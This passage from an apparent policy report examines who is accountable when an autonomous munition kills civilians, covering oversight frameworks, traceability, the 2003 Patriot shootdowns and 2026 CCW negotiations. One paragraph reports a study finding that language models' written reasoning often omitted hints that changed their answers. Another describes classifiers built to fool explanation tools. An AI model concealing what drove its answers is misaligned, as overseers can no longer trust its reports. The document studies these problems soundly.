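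They also point to ship captains, who accept blame for their officers' conduct as part of the job. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, gives a different explanation of why a captain is responsible when her ship causes a collision while she is asleep. The US Navy removes such leaders when they have failed to build an organisation that acts responsibly without constant supervision. On this explanation, the captain answers for her own failure, so the example gives little support to the idea of responsibility without a causal link.

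The duty to sign may also fall to someone who can do little about the weapon. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues hold in *Meaningful human control* (2021) that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. A president has plenty of authority over a munition but almost no ability to judge its software. If the president delegates signing to a brigade commander, the commander may become the kind of human crumple zone that Elish described. Career incentives in the military make this more likely. Bartek Chomanski argues in *A Moral Bind?* (2023) that philosophers' schemes for assigning responsibility neglect the incentives that officers face. For example, a captain who hopes for promotion may sign whatever a colonel asks them to.

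The proposal works better as a safeguard than as a theory of blame. Champagne and Tonkens meant it for machines that choose their own ends, and thought people could answer for existing weapons in the ordinary way. But armies could use it for simpler weapons too. Consent has to be informed, so a software update would cancel the commander's earlier acceptance. In the invented case, somebody would have had to show the commander the new error rate before the next release.

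Under this answer, an individual in the government or the command is a better candidate than any of the four bodies as a whole. A company can't accept responsibility for a war on the state's behalf. A legislature could require the signature, much as the proposed HALO Act would require a designated commander.

### Oversight at three levels

Whoever signs will depend on institutions for information. Ilse Verdiesen, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Virginia Dignum developed a framework for organising those institutions. Verdiesen's doctoral thesis, *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024), is about the same framework. They understand accountability as an obligation to explain one's conduct to a body that can ask questions, judge and impose consequences.

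In their view, accountability can fail in three layers. In the technical layer, the machine's design may prevent anyone from retrieving information about what it did. In the socio-technical layer, where people work with the machine, the information may exist, but the operators may lack the skill or motivation to interpret it. In the governance layer, there may be no institution that makes people explain themselves. Each layer needs controls before, during and after a weapon's use, as in these examples from the Dutch armed forces.

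| | Before use | During use | After use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | UN or NATO mission mandate | Targeting process | Evaluation for parliament |
| Socio-technical | Rules of engagement and limits on the area | Forward air controller, who can control the release of a weapon | After-action report, which goes to the public prosecution office |
| Technical | Weapon control status | Feedback loop, in some guided weapons | Battle damage assessment |

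When Verdiesen and her colleagues applied the framework to autonomous weapons, they found two gaps in the middle column. People set the weapon's goal but have no continuing control over the particular actions it takes to pursue that goal. The military still runs the targeting process, but no independent institution oversees the weapon during its use. They also noted that lessons from one mission often fail to reach the next mandate, because national governments review missions while the UN or NATO writes the mandates.

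Filling the two gaps might not have helped in the invented case. The mistake happened before the mission, at a stage where the framework has a control in every layer. The software changed in the technical layer, but the briefing in the socio-technical layer stayed the same. The framework treats the layers as connected, but someone has to maintain the connections, and a list of controls does not determine who.

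Thompson proposed appointing people to look for faults in an organisation's structure and correct them, or recommend corrections. If they failed, we would know whom to blame for the next disaster, even if many hands caused it. These overseers need independence and inside knowledge, which are hard to combine because the people who know an organisation best often have friends in it. The proposal also adds more hands, as Thompson admitted, and a new official may also fail to read the test report.

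Oversight can also produce lessons without making anyone answer for what happened. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 interviewed hundreds of people and recommended changes to the CIA, the FBI and other institutions, but it deliberately blamed no individual. One of its chairs said a list of "bad actors" would have broken up the commission. Thompson thought not blaming individuals made the report a poorer guide for future decision makers.

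In this framework, the company's work belongs mainly to the technical layer, the command's to the socio-technical layer, and the state's and legislature's to governance. Each looks after part of the system, so unless someone also has to understand how the parts fit together, one person may still understand the weapon while another is accountable for it.

### Whether autonomous weapons create a special gap

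Some philosophers think the search for new arrangements starts from a mistake. Michael Robillard argues in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017) that it is incoherent to suppose that a weapon makes genuine decisions but is not responsible for them. He writes in *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017) that there are "no killer robots, just us". He sees the weapon's behaviour as a complex collective action by the people who design, program and use it, and thinks responsibility works as it does in any other collective action.

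The charge of incoherence is open to doubt, because children make decisions for which we don't hold them fully responsible, as Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers suggests. Robillard's conclusion is stronger for a munition that only compares sensor readings with a profile. But although he rules out the machine, "us" still includes an engineer, an official, a commander and a legislator, and he doesn't choose among them.

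In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) disputes the assumption that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon inflicts harm. His claim covers commanders who can really choose between deploying the weapon, which risks harm, and holding it back, which does not. He takes this as a step towards showing that superiors can be morally responsible because they are in command. However, he considers only control, not what the commander knew, so he can be right even if a commander with false figures, like the one in the invented case, is blameless.

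Filler traces any accountability gap to a deliberate or negligent choice by an institution. This fits the invented case well, because nothing about the software prevented the ministry from correcting the briefing. He also describes how leaders can benefit from such a gap by pleading that they lacked knowledge, control or evidence, which concentrates accountability on their subordinates and dilutes their own. He calls this "moral car washing". But many people may have shaped an institution over many years, so blaming its choices can lead back to the problem of many hands.

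If there is no special responsibility gap, the ordinary tests apply to the company, the state, the command and the legislature. None of them can excuse itself by saying that the weapon made the decision.

### Why both "everyone" and "no one" can seem right

The munition would not have hit the truck if the company had kept the old threshold, the ministry had rejected the update, the brigade had held the munition back or the parliament had refused the money. This shows only that all four were causally responsible. One can still conclude that no one is responsible, because no one party knew the error rate, expected to answer for the strike and had the power to prevent it.

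People's excuses also depend on one another. The engineer trusted the ministry to study the report, the official trusted the company's conclusions, and the commander trusted the briefing, so nobody checked.

Merel Noorman's *Responsibility practices and unmanned military technologies* (2013) treats responsibility for military robots as the outcome of continuing negotiations among the people involved, who have an interest in the result. Blame may be shared so widely that it affects no one, fall on no one at all, or settle on whoever was nearest the weapon. *Humanity in War?*, a 2024 article on criminal law and autonomous weapons, warns of this last danger for an operator who approves a machine's suggested target under pressure. The operator may satisfy the legal tests of causation and intent despite having little time or ability to check the suggestion.

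Thompson advises describing the outcome more precisely. It is easier to say who should have told the brigade about the new error rate during the 19 days after the update than to say who was responsible for the three deaths and everything that led to them. If the ministry had given that job to the official who accepted the update, the official is to blame for not doing it. If it had given the job to nobody, whoever set up the approval process that way is to blame, provided they could have foreseen the danger.

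## How is a strike traced back to design decisions and operators' intentions?

To find out who should have told the brigade about the new error rate, an investigator must work back from a wrecked truck to decisions that people made weeks or years earlier. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues call this connection a backward link, and argue that it should be easy to identify the human decisions that led to any consequence of a system's actions. They also want a forward link, meaning that people know they are responsible for the results when they make such decisions. If nobody kept the records, the backward link is missing even when everyone in the chain decided conscientiously.

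Engineers call this property traceability. Joshua Kroll argued in *Outlining Traceability* (2021) that it requires knowing how and why people created a system, as well as how the system worked. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) quotes a technical definition under which each element of a software product should establish "its reason for existing". In the invented case, the records would have to show that the munition's matching threshold was 0.80, who had lowered it from 0.95, and why.

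According to *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026), many organisations often can't reconstruct which version of a language model was running when something went wrong, who approved its release or why somebody changed it.

### From the impact backwards

Investigators start with witnesses and physical evidence, such as munition fragments. They then work back through the records in the order of this table.

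| Record | Who makes it | Question it answers | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor and decision log | The munition | What happened: what did it detect, and how did it score the truck? | The explosion destroys it, or newer data overwrite it |
| Software and model version | The company, and the technicians who install it | What happened: which threshold did the munition apply? | The label shows the version on order, not the one installed |
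| Mission settings | The operator | Who decided on the area and the time? | The control station saves only the latest settings |
| Orders and briefings | The commander and staff | What did they intend, and what did they know? | Somebody gave part of the briefing orally |
| Approval of the last update | The ministry | Who decided to accept it, and on what evidence? | A signature does not show that anyone read the attachments |
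| Test results | The company or a test centre | What did they know about false matches? | The test area looked nothing like the search area |
| Training data | The company and its labellers | What happened: what could the model have learned? | The company kept the model but deleted the images |
| Specification | The ministry and the company | What did they intend the weapon to do? | It does not mention false matches |

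Suppose all of these survive in the invented case. The log shows that the munition gave the truck a score of 0.87, which passed the new threshold of 0.80 but would have failed the old one. The settings and orders show that the brigade wanted to destroy an air-defence radar. The approval names the ministry official who accepted the update, and the attached test results list more radars found and more false matches. The training images include no weather radars. The specification requires a munition that finds nine radars in ten and sets no limit on false matches, which suggests why the company loosened the threshold.

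An investigator who stopped at the brigade's orders would know only that a commander had sent a munition into an area with civilian vehicles. Some inquiries do stop with the operators. After the destroyer *John McCain* hit an oil tanker in 2017 and ten sailors died, the US Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024), which recounts the collision, argues that people make most safety-critical decisions before a military ever uses a system. It cites a study of aviation mishaps that placed 70 to 90 per cent of safety-relevant decisions in the concept stage.

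Investigators can always find earlier decisions, so they also need a way to discard those that made no difference. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, recommend why-because analysis. Investigators draw a graph of the events that led to an accident, including things that should have happened but did not. They test each link by asking whether the later event would still have happened without the earlier one. The looser threshold counts as a cause, because the munition would have ignored a score of 0.87 before the update. The hour of the launch probably doesn't count if the truck had stood in the same place all week.

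### Connecting one record to the next

An investigator can follow this trail only if each record identifies the next. For software, version control provides many of these links by storing every change to a program with its author, the time and a note of the reason. It also computes a hash of the files, a short string of characters that changes if even one character in a file changes. If the munition outputs the hash of its installed software before launch, the investigator can match it to one version in the company's archive. For a learned model, the archive has to contain the numerical weights, because training again on the same data can produce a slightly different model.

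The Australian government's Digital Transformation Agency, in *Statement 4*, wants records of who modified an AI system, under what authority and for what reason. The reason is likely to be the weakest part of the record, because a note such as "Improve detection" would be true of the looser threshold but would leave out the false matches.

Provenance records, the equivalent of version control for data, show where each training image came from, who labelled it and which versions of the model were trained on it. An investigator could use them to find out whether the instructions for labellers ever mentioned weather radars. The Alan Turing Institute's *Model Development Audit Trails* describes a combined record of data, training settings, test results and decisions to deploy.

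Engineers also link requirements to tests. If the ministry had limited false matches to 0.5 per cent of civilian lookalikes, they would link that limit to the threshold and to the test that checks it. Anyone who changed the threshold could then see that the old test result no longer counted. These links go out of date when people change one linked item without updating the other. Maintaining them can be expensive, according to *When Traceability Goes Awry* (2022), and *Why don't we trace?* (2023) found that people still do most of the work by hand. In the invented case, nobody had linked the error figure in the commander's briefing to the software version it described, so the figure stayed there after the software changed.

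Software can protect a log against later changes by including in each new entry the hash of the entry before it. If someone alters an old entry, its hash changes and no longer matches the copy in the next entry. A company that controls the whole log could recalculate all the later hashes, so an outside body should regularly receive the latest hash. Even then, the method can't detect entries that were false when written or events that were never logged.

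### A flight recorder for a weapon that explodes

In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. They call it an ethical black box because they think not having one would be unethical. It would continuously record what the robot senses, the commands it sends to its motors and its software's main decisions. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022) presents a draft open standard for such a device.

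Recorders have limited storage and overwrite their oldest data. An aircraft's recorder typically keeps the last 17 to 25 hours, while a car's may keep only 30 seconds. Thirty seconds would be too little for a munition that searches for 40 minutes, because investigators need to know which vehicles it rejected as well as which one it struck. If it rejected several similar trucks that day, they need to explain why it struck this one.

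A munition's records are harder to recover than a care robot's because the munition destroys itself when it works, and its remains usually lie in enemy territory. The munition could send a last image, its score and its software hash just before impact. But the enemy may jam the signal, and commanders may forbid transmissions that could reveal the weapon's position.

Investigators also have to read a recorder's data alongside what people remember. Winfield and colleagues work through a fictional accident in which an elderly woman falls at home and her robot does not call for help. The cleaner tells investigators that she regularly wipes the robot with disinfectant, as the retirement complex requires. They then read the recorder, which shows that the robot kept losing its wireless connection and that its sensors were producing errors. They conclude from both sources that the disinfectant had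 almost certainly damaged the sensors. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) had volunteers act out an accident while others investigated it using interviews and recorder data.

People talk more freely if the investigators can't punish them. In aviation, nobody may use the information from a major safety inquiry to discipline individuals or support legal claims. Under such a rule, the ministry official might admit they hadn't read the test report, and the ministry could change its procedure. But a prosecutor would have to gather evidence separately, from a witness who has reason to keep quiet.

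### Who knew about the 2 per cent

Suppose the brigade's search area contains 40 civilian vehicles that look enough like an air-defence radar to confuse the software. The munition examines each of them once, and its errors are independent. Before the update it wrongly matched 0.5 per cent of such vehicles, so the chance of at least one wrong match in the mission was 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or about 18 per cent. The update raised the rate to 2 per cent, and the chance to 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55 per cent. (These rates are higher than in the example of the 200 trucks because they cover only lookalikes.)

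The briefing still gave the old figure of 0.5 per cent. On the traditional definition, which Devitt applies to soldiers, knowledge is a true belief held on good grounds. The commander believed the old figure on good grounds, but it was no longer true. To establish who knew the new figure, the investigator needs a series of records, each of which proves a little more than the last.

| Record | What it proves if it survives | What follows if it is missing |
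|---|---|---|
| The company's test report, with the 2 per cent figure | The engineer who signed it knew | The company can say that nobody had measured the rate |
| The ministry's receipt for the report | The ministry had the figure | The company says it sent the report, and the ministry says it never arrived |
| An acceptance form on which the official wrote "2 per cent" | The official knew | The official could have known, but may not have read the report |
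| The briefing sheet, with the commander's signature | The commander had the old figure | The commander will find it hard to prove that the figure was wrong |

The design of the acceptance form affects whether an investigator can tell an official who knowingly took the risk from one who was careless. If the form requires only a signature, the investigator can conclude that the official should have known the error rate, but not that they did. Requiring officials to copy out the rate would show that they knew it, and would also make it harder to accept an update without reading the report.

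A missing receipt affects some kinds of responsibility more than others. A prosecutor who had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that someone at the ministry knew the figure would probably give up. In an American civil case, the company might lose the *Boyle* defence if it could not show that it had warned the government. The state's responsibility would change least. Either the ministry had the figure and did not pass it on, or it accepted an update without finding out how often the software went wrong. A tribunal could treat either as a failure to take feasible precautions.

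Proof that a warning was sent does not show that it was useful. In February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, after a Patriot air-defence battery failed to track it. The battery's software had a timing error that grew the longer its computer ran, and the computer had been running for more than 100 hours. As *Machine Failing* recounts, specialists knew about the error and had developed a patch, but they gave it low priority because they doubted that soldiers would go so long without a restart. The US General Accounting Office found in 1992 that the Army had warned Patriot users about "very long run times" four days before the strike, but had not specified how long that was.

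The investigator also has to show that the right figure would have changed the commander's decision. Most commanders will say afterwards that it would have. Devitt's proposed advance control directive would be better evidence, since lawyers can examine it after an incident. A directive that capped the chance of a wrong match at 25 per cent would have allowed the mission at 18 per cent and forbidden it at 55, so the wrong figure in the briefing would clearly have contributed to the deaths.

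### Why the model matched the truck

The software's score of 0.87 for the truck can't be explained from a log that only records the score. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) predicted that a recorder would let an investigator discover "exactly why" a robot had made an incorrect decision. That prediction concerned robots with an ethical governor, a module that reasons about whether an action is permissible. The recorder would store the module's internal states. A neural network has no comparable list of considerations, so an investigator could have every number it computed and still not find a reason that a person could assess.

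Researchers have built tools meant to supply the reason. One kind produces a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affected the output. It might show, for example, that the software relied on the truck's antenna. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested several of these tools by replacing the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers. Some tools' maps changed as they should, but others stayed almost the same, so they can't have depended much on what the classifiers had learned.

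A developer can also make explanations misleading on purpose. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed this in 2020 with LIME and SHAP, two of the most widely used explanation tools. They built classifiers that decided cases by race, but the tools attributed the decisions to harmless features. An investigator should therefore be wary of an explanation if the manufacturer chose the tool and could have adapted the model to it.

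Language models can describe their reasoning, but the description may leave out factors that affected the answer. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic slipped hints about the answers into test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint about 25 per cent of the time, and that of DeepSeek's R1 about 39 per cent. Both models are now old and newer ones may do better, but a targeting program's own account of a recommendation would still need checking against other evidence.

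Running the software again is usually more reliable than asking for an explanation. If the company has kept the exact version and the brigade has the sensor data, the investigator can erase the antenna from the image and see whether the score falls below 0.80. They can also feed in pictures of other weather radars to find out whether the mistake was a one-off or would happen every time. An edited image may produce a strange result only because it looks unlike anything in the training data. But rerunning the software tests what the model does, and other experts can repeat the test.

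### What people meant

Logs don't record intentions. A control station's log may show that an operator pressed a switch at 14:06, but not what the operator expected to happen. Courts infer intention and knowledge from the circumstances, which the International Criminal Court's rules expressly allow. For an autonomous weapon, these include the target profile, the boundaries of the search area, recorded radio traffic and the options that planners rejected. Evidence that planners rejected an otherwise equal area because it contained fewer civilian vehicles would be far more incriminating than anything in the munition's memory.

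People also write records to protect themselves. An approval form may state that the signatory has "considered all relevant risks" because a lawyer put those words on every form. Officials who expect an inquiry may discuss their doubts by telephone and put only their conclusions in writing. Stricter record-keeping can make this worse if people believe that investigators will use every recorded doubt against them. Messages written before the strike for ordinary purposes are usually better evidence than statements prepared afterwards.

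Some records exist but stay secret, such as the Pentagon's findings on the Minab school and the full reports on the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003.

### The Tornado and the Hornet

In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

The British Tornado was the first allied aircraft that a Patriot unit shot down in 2003. It was returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March when a Patriot battery mistook it for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and shot it down, killing both crew members. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry had access to the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses. Its published summary, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), lists eight contributory factors.

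One factor was the rule the Patriot's computer used to classify targets. It identified missiles partly by their flight path, and its criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Tornado met those criteria as it began its descent. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. In autonomous weapons terms, the target profile was too broad for where the Army was using it.

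Both the aircraft and the battery had problems with their identification equipment. Allied aircraft carried IFF (identification friend or foe), which answers a radio signal with a code. The battery could send the encrypted signal, Mode 4, but nobody had loaded the codes for the simpler Mode 1. The Tornado did not answer in Mode 4, and the battery could not check it in Mode 1. The board thought the missing codes had made the accident more likely. It concluded that the aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. When the fault began could not be determined from the records. Ground crew had checked the IFF before the engines started, and a British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft had logged no problem. However, the board found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any signal during the flight.

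The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, but not to recognise false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. They also knew little about the airspace around them, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they had to relay messages through a neighbouring battery.

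US Central Command gave a much narrower public account. It attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's IFF and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). On the same day, the junior British defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame". Both governments accepted that the IFF had failed, but only the British one publicly criticised the Patriot's criteria.

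The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet, shot down near Karbala on 2 April. Its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's summary, which took more than 20 months to appear. One battery mistook the aircraft for a missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake, as did a second battery after that. Each report made the other units more confident. According to the summary, the command centre ordered two missiles launched. The summary did not explain why the operators had mistaken a jet for a faster missile.

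*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives a different account of the order. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s, led the Army's later study of its crews. He writes that after the Tornado shootdown, units kept their launchers on standby so that commanders could take a second look before the system fired. When a false missile track appeared, which investigators later attributed to radar interference, the officer directing the batteries gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer only wanted to prepare the launchers, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.

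A recording of those words would fit either account. To learn what the officer meant, an investigator would have to know whether the officer remembered that the batteries were in automatic mode, which no log of the system's settings could show. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considers that unfair because the board used hindsight to judge a crew that had done what the Army trained it to do. Central Command had announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

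Other inquiries looked beyond the crews. According to an Army briefing reported in *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003), 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to track everything else in the air. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, blamed the poor performance of Mode 4, weak communication between air-defence systems and automatic operation suited to heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles, while allied aircraft flew some 41,000 missions. Two of those flights ended in shootdowns by Patriots, a rate of about one in 20,000. At that rate, testers would have to simulate about 60,000 flights to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one shootdown.

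The board also admitted that there was often "insufficient data to pin down the exact causes of failure", although it had heard from the Army, the Air Force, Central Command and Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer. *Machine Failing* traces responsibility back furthest, placing much of it on senior procurement officials and contractors, whose way of developing software gave soldiers too little say until it was too late to change the design.

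These disagreements are only partly about facts. *From Traceability to Justifiability* points out that a traced record does not settle whether a choice was justified. Investigators can agree on what the Patriot's criteria were and still disagree about whether broad criteria were a reasonable way to protect soldiers from missiles. In the Tornado case, the public record does not identify who set the criteria. The British summary criticises them but names no person or office, so an outsider can trace the shootdown only to a setting in the Patriot's computer.

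## What records and audits do current rules require?

The public could not learn who set the Patriot's criteria, and no international rule required either government to tell them. International law requires most states to check that a new weapon is lawful, but it has almost no rules on keeping records of who decided what. Some national policies require more, but the governments that wrote them can rewrite or waive them. The standards that add further detail are voluntary.

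### Binding law: the legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires the treaty's more than 170 parties to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts the weapon, so a country that buys munitions abroad must do its own review.

The United States is not a party to Additional Protocol I, but it has reviewed new weapons under Pentagon policy since 1974, three years before states adopted the protocol. Türkiye is not a party either, and in September 2026 it objected when the CCW expert group's draft used Article 36's wording. According to the United Nations transcript, Ukraine's delegate replied that some states outside the protocol have effective review procedures, while some parties have none.

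Article 36 does not require a state to put its review in writing or show it to anyone outside the government. Britain has published a description of how it reviews weapons, but not the reviews themselves. In the invented case, the ministry could truthfully tell the three families that its lawyers had approved the munition. The families could not find out which software version the lawyers had examined or what error rate they had assumed.

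Reviewers also assess a weapon's normal or expected use, as Singapore's delegate reminded the expert group in a UN-transcribed session. They do not approve individual missions. They might conclude that a radar-hunting munition is lawful over open sea but needs restrictions near towns. Those restrictions protect people near towns only if the brigade knows about them.

The European Union's AI Act is also binding law, and it imposes record-keeping duties that Article 36 lacks. It requires companies to keep automatic logs from high-risk civilian systems for at least six months and technical documentation for ten years. But Article 2(3) of the Act excludes systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells the same recognition software to a customs service and an army may therefore have to keep these records for the customs system but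 not for the army's.

### When an update needs a new review

Article 36 refers to a "new" weapon without defining when a change makes an old one new. In its 2006 guide to legal reviews, the ICRC advised states to also review weapons they modify after an earlier review. That advice is hard to follow literally for software, because a company may issue an update every week.

The draft that the expert group discussed in early September 2026 would have had states review any change with a "substantial impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. New Zealand pointed out that states may need a review to find out whether the impact is substantial. The United Kingdom preferred "material", a standard more familiar to lawyers who review weapons. The United Arab Emirates wanted to keep "substantial" so that a minor amendment would not automatically lead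 to a review. Stop Killer Robots (2026) had asked in March for the removal of a similar qualifier, "significant". The United States proposed reviewing changes that could make a weapon unlawful in all circumstances, or substantially alter the circumstances in which its use is lawful. Russia thought the draft clause added nothing to the ordinary duty of legal review.

The looser threshold in the hypothetical case would probably meet any of these tests. It raised the rate of false matches among civilian lookalikes from 0.5 to 2 per cent, which could make it unlawful to use the munition near a town. But New Zealand's objection still applies, because no one would know about the increase without measuring it.

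A practical answer is to retest every update and send the lawyers only those that change the error rates. The retest must be large enough to detect a change. If the true false-match rate is 2 per cent, a test on 50 lookalikes has a 36 per cent chance of producing no false matches (0.98⁵⁰), and a test on 150 still has a 5 per cent chance. To show with the same confidence that the rate is no worse than the old 0.5 per cent, testers would need about 600 lookalikes without an error. A record of "tested, no errors found" therefore means little unless it also gives the number and kind of objects tested.

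### National policy: Washington and London

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 binds the department's staff but is not a statute. Under the 2023 version, most autonomous weapons need two senior reviews in addition to a legal review. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the project before formal development. The same officials must approve the weapon again before fielding, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. The deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews for urgent military need. Some weapons are exempt, including operator-supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attack.

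The directive also requires realistic testing, and it deals with updates more directly than Article 36 does. If a weapon's operating state changes, for example through machine learning, it must go through testing and evaluation again. A weapon that the department has already approved needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments or targets change substantially. In the invented case, the company could argue that it needs no new review because it changed one number and left the algorithm alone, but the retesting rule would be harder to avoid.

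All this may change soon, through the rewrite that President Trump ordered in June 2026 or the defence bills before Congress.

Britain's counterpart is Joint Service Publication 936, the Ministry of Defence's policy on dependable AI, issued in November 2024. It covers AI across the ministry, including office software. The main defence organisations must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and project teams must assess a system's risks and document how they manage those risks throughout its life. A named officer helps with tracing because an investigator knows whom to ask first. However, that officer may be responsible for dozens of systems and know too little about any particular threshold to meet the tracing condition.

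The American directive is stricter than the British policy about who must approve an autonomous weapon and when it needs retesting. The British policy puts more emphasis on documentation and on naming who is responsible, but it has no special approval procedure for autonomous weapons comparable to the Pentagon's senior review. Neither policy gives the victims of a strike a right to see any records.

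### Voluntary standards

NATO's members adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. One of them, "explainability and traceability", calls for AI applications that are appropriately understandable and transparent, with review methods and checks by NATO or national authorities. It does not specify which records to keep or for how long, and NATO cannot penalise a member that keeps none. The Pentagon's 2020 traceability principle is more specific and mentions auditable methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation.

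The most detailed voluntary guidance is a framework published in 2024 by a research group at the standards arm of the IEEE, a professional association of engineers. It covers human decision-making throughout the life of an autonomous defence system, from the first decision to develop it until its retirement, and sets out issues that people have to settle along the way. This suits the problem of many hands, because it draws attention to early choices that an approval form signed at the end would not record. A supplier can ignore the framework without penalty unless a ministry makes it binding by writing it into a contract.

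### What the expert group took out

The CCW expert group came close to recommending traceability to every party to the convention, but the term's place in the draft was insecure. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reported that participants in a January consultation had noticed that predictability, traceability and reliability were missing from the draft. By June the draft included them again, together with explainability, and in July they appeared in paragraph 39(c). That paragraph used "should", and Le Poidevin (2026), reporting for Reuters, described the text as non-binding.

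The table traces the main provisions using the ICRC's August working paper, the United Nations transcripts and a comparison of the drafts in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean news magazine Hankyoreh 21.

| Subject | July draft | Revised draft, 3 September | Report adopted on 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | Yes, "adequately" | Yes, with no qualifier | Not mentioned |
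| Reliable | Yes, "adequately" | Yes, "adequately" | Not mentioned |
| Traceable | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Explainable | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Changes to an existing weapon | Review those that affect targeting functions or expected effects | Much the same | No such clause |
| Legal review of the weapon | Yes | Yes | Yes, according to each state's obligations |

Pakistan made the fullest case for keeping all four terms, according to the United Nations transcript of 2 September. It argued that humans have to judge before an attack whether it will comply with IHL. They can do that only if the weapon is predictable, meaning they can anticipate its behaviour, and reliable, meaning it behaves that way consistently. After a strike, nobody can investigate it or hold an individual to account without traceability and explainability. Pakistan called the terms the "load-bearing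 connection" between the paragraphs on control and those on accountability.

Russia considered the terms unclear and offered to work on definitions. India could accept "predictable" and "reliable", with some rewording, but had reservations about the other two because they are not terms of IHL and it did not know how they would affect weapon design. In the same speech, India asked states to ensure "proper tracing and record keeping" throughout a weapon's life to keep it from terrorists. Tracking who has a munition is simpler than reconstructing its decisions, but India evidently did not object to lifelong records as such.

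Other objections concerned predictability. Israel argued that IHL requires attackers to reasonably assess the expected harm, and that battles often bring unexpected events. Türkiye said that absolute predictability is an unrealistic standard for systems that learn. Pakistan answered the next day that nobody was seeking absolute predictability, and it was open to a qualifier such as "adequately", which France, Japan and others had also suggested. This dispute looks easy to resolve, because a commander needs the error rate to estimate the risk, and that rate can be predictable even if individual errors are not. A good test can show that the munition will mistake about two in every hundred lookalikes for a radar, although nobody can say which ones.

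The United States argued that IHL contains no abstract duty to understand a weapon, and it wanted to tie any such measure to the existing rules on attacks. Its proposed wording still included testing to assess reliability. According to the United Nations transcript, the United States said on 3 September that it would prefer to delete paragraph 39(c) altogether, and Israel agreed. The Pentagon had adopted its own traceability principle, so the United States probably objected less to keeping records than to a text that might later become law.

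Ireland responded that IHL sets a minimum, which states can add to. It cited the convention's amended protocol on landmines and booby-traps, which contains technical design requirements that general IHL does not. For example, an anti-personnel mine must be as easy for a metal detector to find as eight grams of iron. The protocol also requires parties to record where they lay mines and to keep those records. The United States, Russia, India, Israel and Türkiye have all joined it, so they have already accepted a binding duty to keep records about a weapon that strikes without a human choosing the victim. This makes it hard to argue that such a duty has no place in the convention.

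A representative of the University of Nottingham answered the complaint about unclear terms on 3 September, Hankyoreh 21 reports, by defining traceability as recording, preserving and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. The British delegation had given a similar explanation the day before. It said that in technical usage "traceable" generally means being able to reconstruct the data and logic behind an output, not being able to trace a weapon back to an accountable decision-maker. Because this is close to explainability, Britain suggested using only "explainable". The revised draft that the Chair circulated the next morning instead dropped "explainable" and kept "traceable".

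Britain's distinction matters for the tracing condition because a log could reconstruct every calculation behind the strike on the weather radar without showing which official accepted the update. A rule requiring traceability only in the engineers' sense would help investigators explain the munition's behaviour, but they would still need records of people's decisions to find out who should answer for it.

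Utrecht University, speaking also for the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security, proposed preserving the substance without the disputed word. It suggested adding to the paragraph on internal mechanisms that states should keep enough records, such as operational logs, to review how a weapon had functioned. The Chair shortened that paragraph instead.

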